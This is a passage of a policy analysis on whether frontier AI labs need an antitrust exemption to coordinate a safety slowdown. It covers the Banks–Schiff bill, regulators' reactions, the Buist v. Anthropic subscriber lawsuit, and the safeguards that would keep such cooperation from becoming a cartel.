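In his 12 September essay calling for pacing, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the laboratories "or at least" enabled them. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he said the government wouldn't need to take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". It isn't clear that a waiver for conversations would also protect an agreement reached during them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies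 had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI said it didn't need one. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He cited the airline industry as a precedent for rivals cooperating on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that a spokesperson traced the talks to July, when Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body.

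Outsiders know little about what the three companies discussed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down. If so, Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because companies probably don't need a waiver to discuss tests and share warnings, but they would need legal protection to limit one another's training.

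FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking at Georgetown University on the same day as Lehane, said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were asking for barriers to entry and that the exemption made the request more suspicious. The Indian Express reports that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

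Ferguson was right to look at the two requests together, since a barrier to entry makes a cartel easier to sustain. But the companies would not need an exemption to obey a law that slowed them all, because obeying a law isn't an agreement between competitors. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would let the government set the pace. If Congress passed it, a company that still wanted an exemption for private limits on training would have to explain what the law failed to do.

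The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, head of its antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow safety cooperation and said anyone from a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". According to Mondaq, the department was reportedly considering new guidance. The department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue, though this often takes months, according to Just Security.

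Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, the former head of the FTC, argued that existing laws covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI firms don't have to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

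Kanter's view is convincing for an ordinary defect, which a company can repair by itself. It doesn't solve the problem in the two-developer game, where the careful company loses customers to the fast one. Khan's approach could help, because a law that punished every company for selling a dangerous model would make racing less profitable, even for companies outside a pact. But courts mostly act after the harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic.

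Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. But they accept that safety talks may go ahead, since they propose a way to structure them until the US government takes the lead.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, published a survey of antitrust experts on this question. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed to a history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another said that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. The Chamber does not name the experts or give a count of their answers, so the survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

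With guidance, companies would know when the federal agencies were likely to sue. State governments and customers could still sue, although a judge might find the guidance persuasive. The FTC and the Justice Department had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors until they withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead notes that Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

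### What the Banks and Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to provide such an exemption. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it mainly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models. But the bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes these dangers more likely.

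The bill would protect companies when they share information and help each other with the listed risks, and when they agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI to reduce those risks. In principle, it would therefore cover a training cap as well as the sharing of warnings. News reports that described it as a bill about sharing information left out the agreements to delay or limit AI, which matter most for pacing its development.

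Under the bill, companies that wanted to limit releases or training would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If somebody sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, which means no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. Suppose a training cap saved each company $2 billion. A plaintiff would say the saving was one of its purposes, the companies would call it a side effect, and the judge would have to work out what executives had wanted, the same question about motive that has divided observers since 2023.

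Just Security argues that these safeguards would make abuse highly unlikely. The article's authors had given the senators' offices advice on the bill through the Law Reform Institute, which supports it. The text has several weaknesses that they don't discuss:

- It specifically rules out price-fixing and boycotts under the exemption for sharing information, but not under the one for joint delays. The exclusive-purpose test should still catch price-fixing. A joint refusal to deal with a supposedly reckless rival might pass as a safety measure.
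- If the companies proved their purpose, the attorney general could stop them only by showing that their agreement was likely to increase the listed AI risks overall. Showing that it had ruined a smaller competitor wouldn't be enough.
- The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so an excluded developer might not know what its rivals had agreed.
- The companies would need to give notice but not to wait for approval, and the bill sets no date on which a restriction must end.

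Just Security also points out that small developers could use the exemption, which is useful because none of them currently belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. But the bill would only permit small developers to cooperate, and would not give them a right to join an agreement between larger ones.

Google endorsed the bill and praised its help with sharing threat information and developing standards, but didn't mention joint delays. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the sponsors' list of supporters. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* contains a similar exemption from Representative Bob Latta. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Such exemptions provide no legal protection until they become law.

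### The lawsuit over a public slowdown

The next day, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*, No. 3:26-cv-10693). They allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September.

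The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. They have asked for an order against joint limits on development speed, training capacity and release dates. Each company could still take safety measures on its own.

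The plaintiffs are also seeking triple damages, which American law allows in private antitrust cases. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the alleged pact made a $20 monthly subscription worth 50 cents less. Each subscriber would lose $6 a year and could claim $18, which comes to $540 million for 30 million subscribers. To calculate any real loss, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, which would be very difficult.

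The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The complaint traces the coordination back to a July statement about competitive pressure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The last column below lists alternative readings that the companies could offer.

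| Date in 2026 | Public statement | What the plaintiffs say it shows | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | People at AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | The beginning of the coordination | They were describing a problem without agreeing on a solution |
| 12 September | Amodei proposed a slowdown and said that some talks would need a waiver | An offer from someone who knew the legal risk | He wanted permission before acting |
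| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him | Acceptance of the offer | They shared his opinion, and Hassabis said that the details needed work |
| 14 September | Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption or a law | An intention to go ahead anyway | He meant steps that were already lawful, such as admitting evaluators |
| 15 September | Lehane confirmed that the companies had been talking | Confirmation of the agreement | They were discussing tests and standards |

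These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when Arab 48 reported on the case on 21 September.

### When does support become an agreement?

Several companies can announce the same thing without having agreed with one another to do so. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because the complaint didn't give enough reason to think they had agreed to. Each company might have decided independently that expanding was a bad idea. AI developers that slowed down after the Hugging Face attack could similarly argue that each made its own decision.

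However, companies can form a cartel without a signed contract or a secret meeting. In 1939 the Court considered a letter that a Texas cinema chain had sent to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received the same letter. They largely did what it asked, and the Court let a judge infer an agreement from their behaviour. A public essay could work like that letter, so Amodei's decision to publish his proposal doesn't automatically protect the companies.

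The evidence so far looks weaker than in the cinema case. Altman's only specific promise in his reply to Amodei was to admit independent evaluators. None of the statements set a limit on training or a date for the next release, and no joint slowdown followed. An agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out, but subscribers can't recover damages for a slowdown that never happened.

Plaintiffs can strengthen their case by showing that a company did something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same. Judges treat such behaviour as a sign of agreement because a company acting alone would usually have avoided it. The coordination explanation predicts that AI labs will behave this way. Evidence that would convince a safety researcher that rivals were restraining a race, such as a promise to match a delay and a way to check it, would therefore also help the subscribers in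 court.

If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal messages, which might reveal their motives. Messages about a shared fear of an accident would support the companies' own account, though they wouldn't provide a defence under *Professional Engineers*. Messages about saving money or keeping Cohere out of the market would undermine that account and weaken the companies' legal case.

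### Safeguards for lawful cooperation

Some safeguards against cartels do little to protect newcomers, and vice versa. For example, opening an agreement to every developer makes it harder to use against outsiders, but it could also produce a more complete cartel, because customers would have no outside developer to buy from.

| Safeguard | Protection against a cartel | Protection for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
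| Officials must approve and supervise the agreement | Strong, if they can refuse it or end it | Depends on whether they must consider newcomers |
| The companies publish its terms | Customers and enforcers can object | Newcomers can see what they would have to do |
| Any developer can join on equal terms | Weak, and possibly harmful | Strong, if joining is cheap |
| The agreement ends on a fixed date | Strong, unless renewal is automatic | Limits how long a bad rule can hurt them |
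| An outsider holds confidential data | Stops rivals from learning one another's plans | Protects a newcomer's secrets from larger members |
| The companies share tests and tools for free | Very weak | Strong |

Government supervision would do the most to prevent a cartel, because officials could limit a delay to the time needed to fix a particular danger. But the officials might rely on the largest companies for advice, and a supervisor concerned only with safety might welcome having fewer developers to watch. Antitrust officials would also need the power to reject an agreement that harmed competitors without good reason.

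Felstead suggests building on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which encourages joint research. The Act guarantees that courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. He proposes that Congress extend it to restrictions tied to a specific safety problem, under a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. Under such a rule, a newly discovered way to make a model help with a biological weapon could justify a short joint delay, but a general wish to slow the race could not.

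The same law requires the government to publish the names of companies that register a research project and a general description of their work. The Banks and Schiff bill could include a similar requirement. The companies would have good reason to keep the details of an unrepaired flaw secret, but they could still publish who had agreed to a delay and for how long. A start-up could then ask to join, or tell the Justice Department that the agreement was hurting it.

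Publication and open membership would do the most to prevent exclusion, provided that newcomers could afford to join. A small developer might need free tests, and more time to meet a security requirement that Google already satisfies. It should also be free not to join. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to smaller AI companies, so if they agreed to punish developers outside a pact, they could stop a rival from training its models. If they think an outsider is dangerous, they should have to take their evidence to a regulator instead of cutting off the developer themselves.
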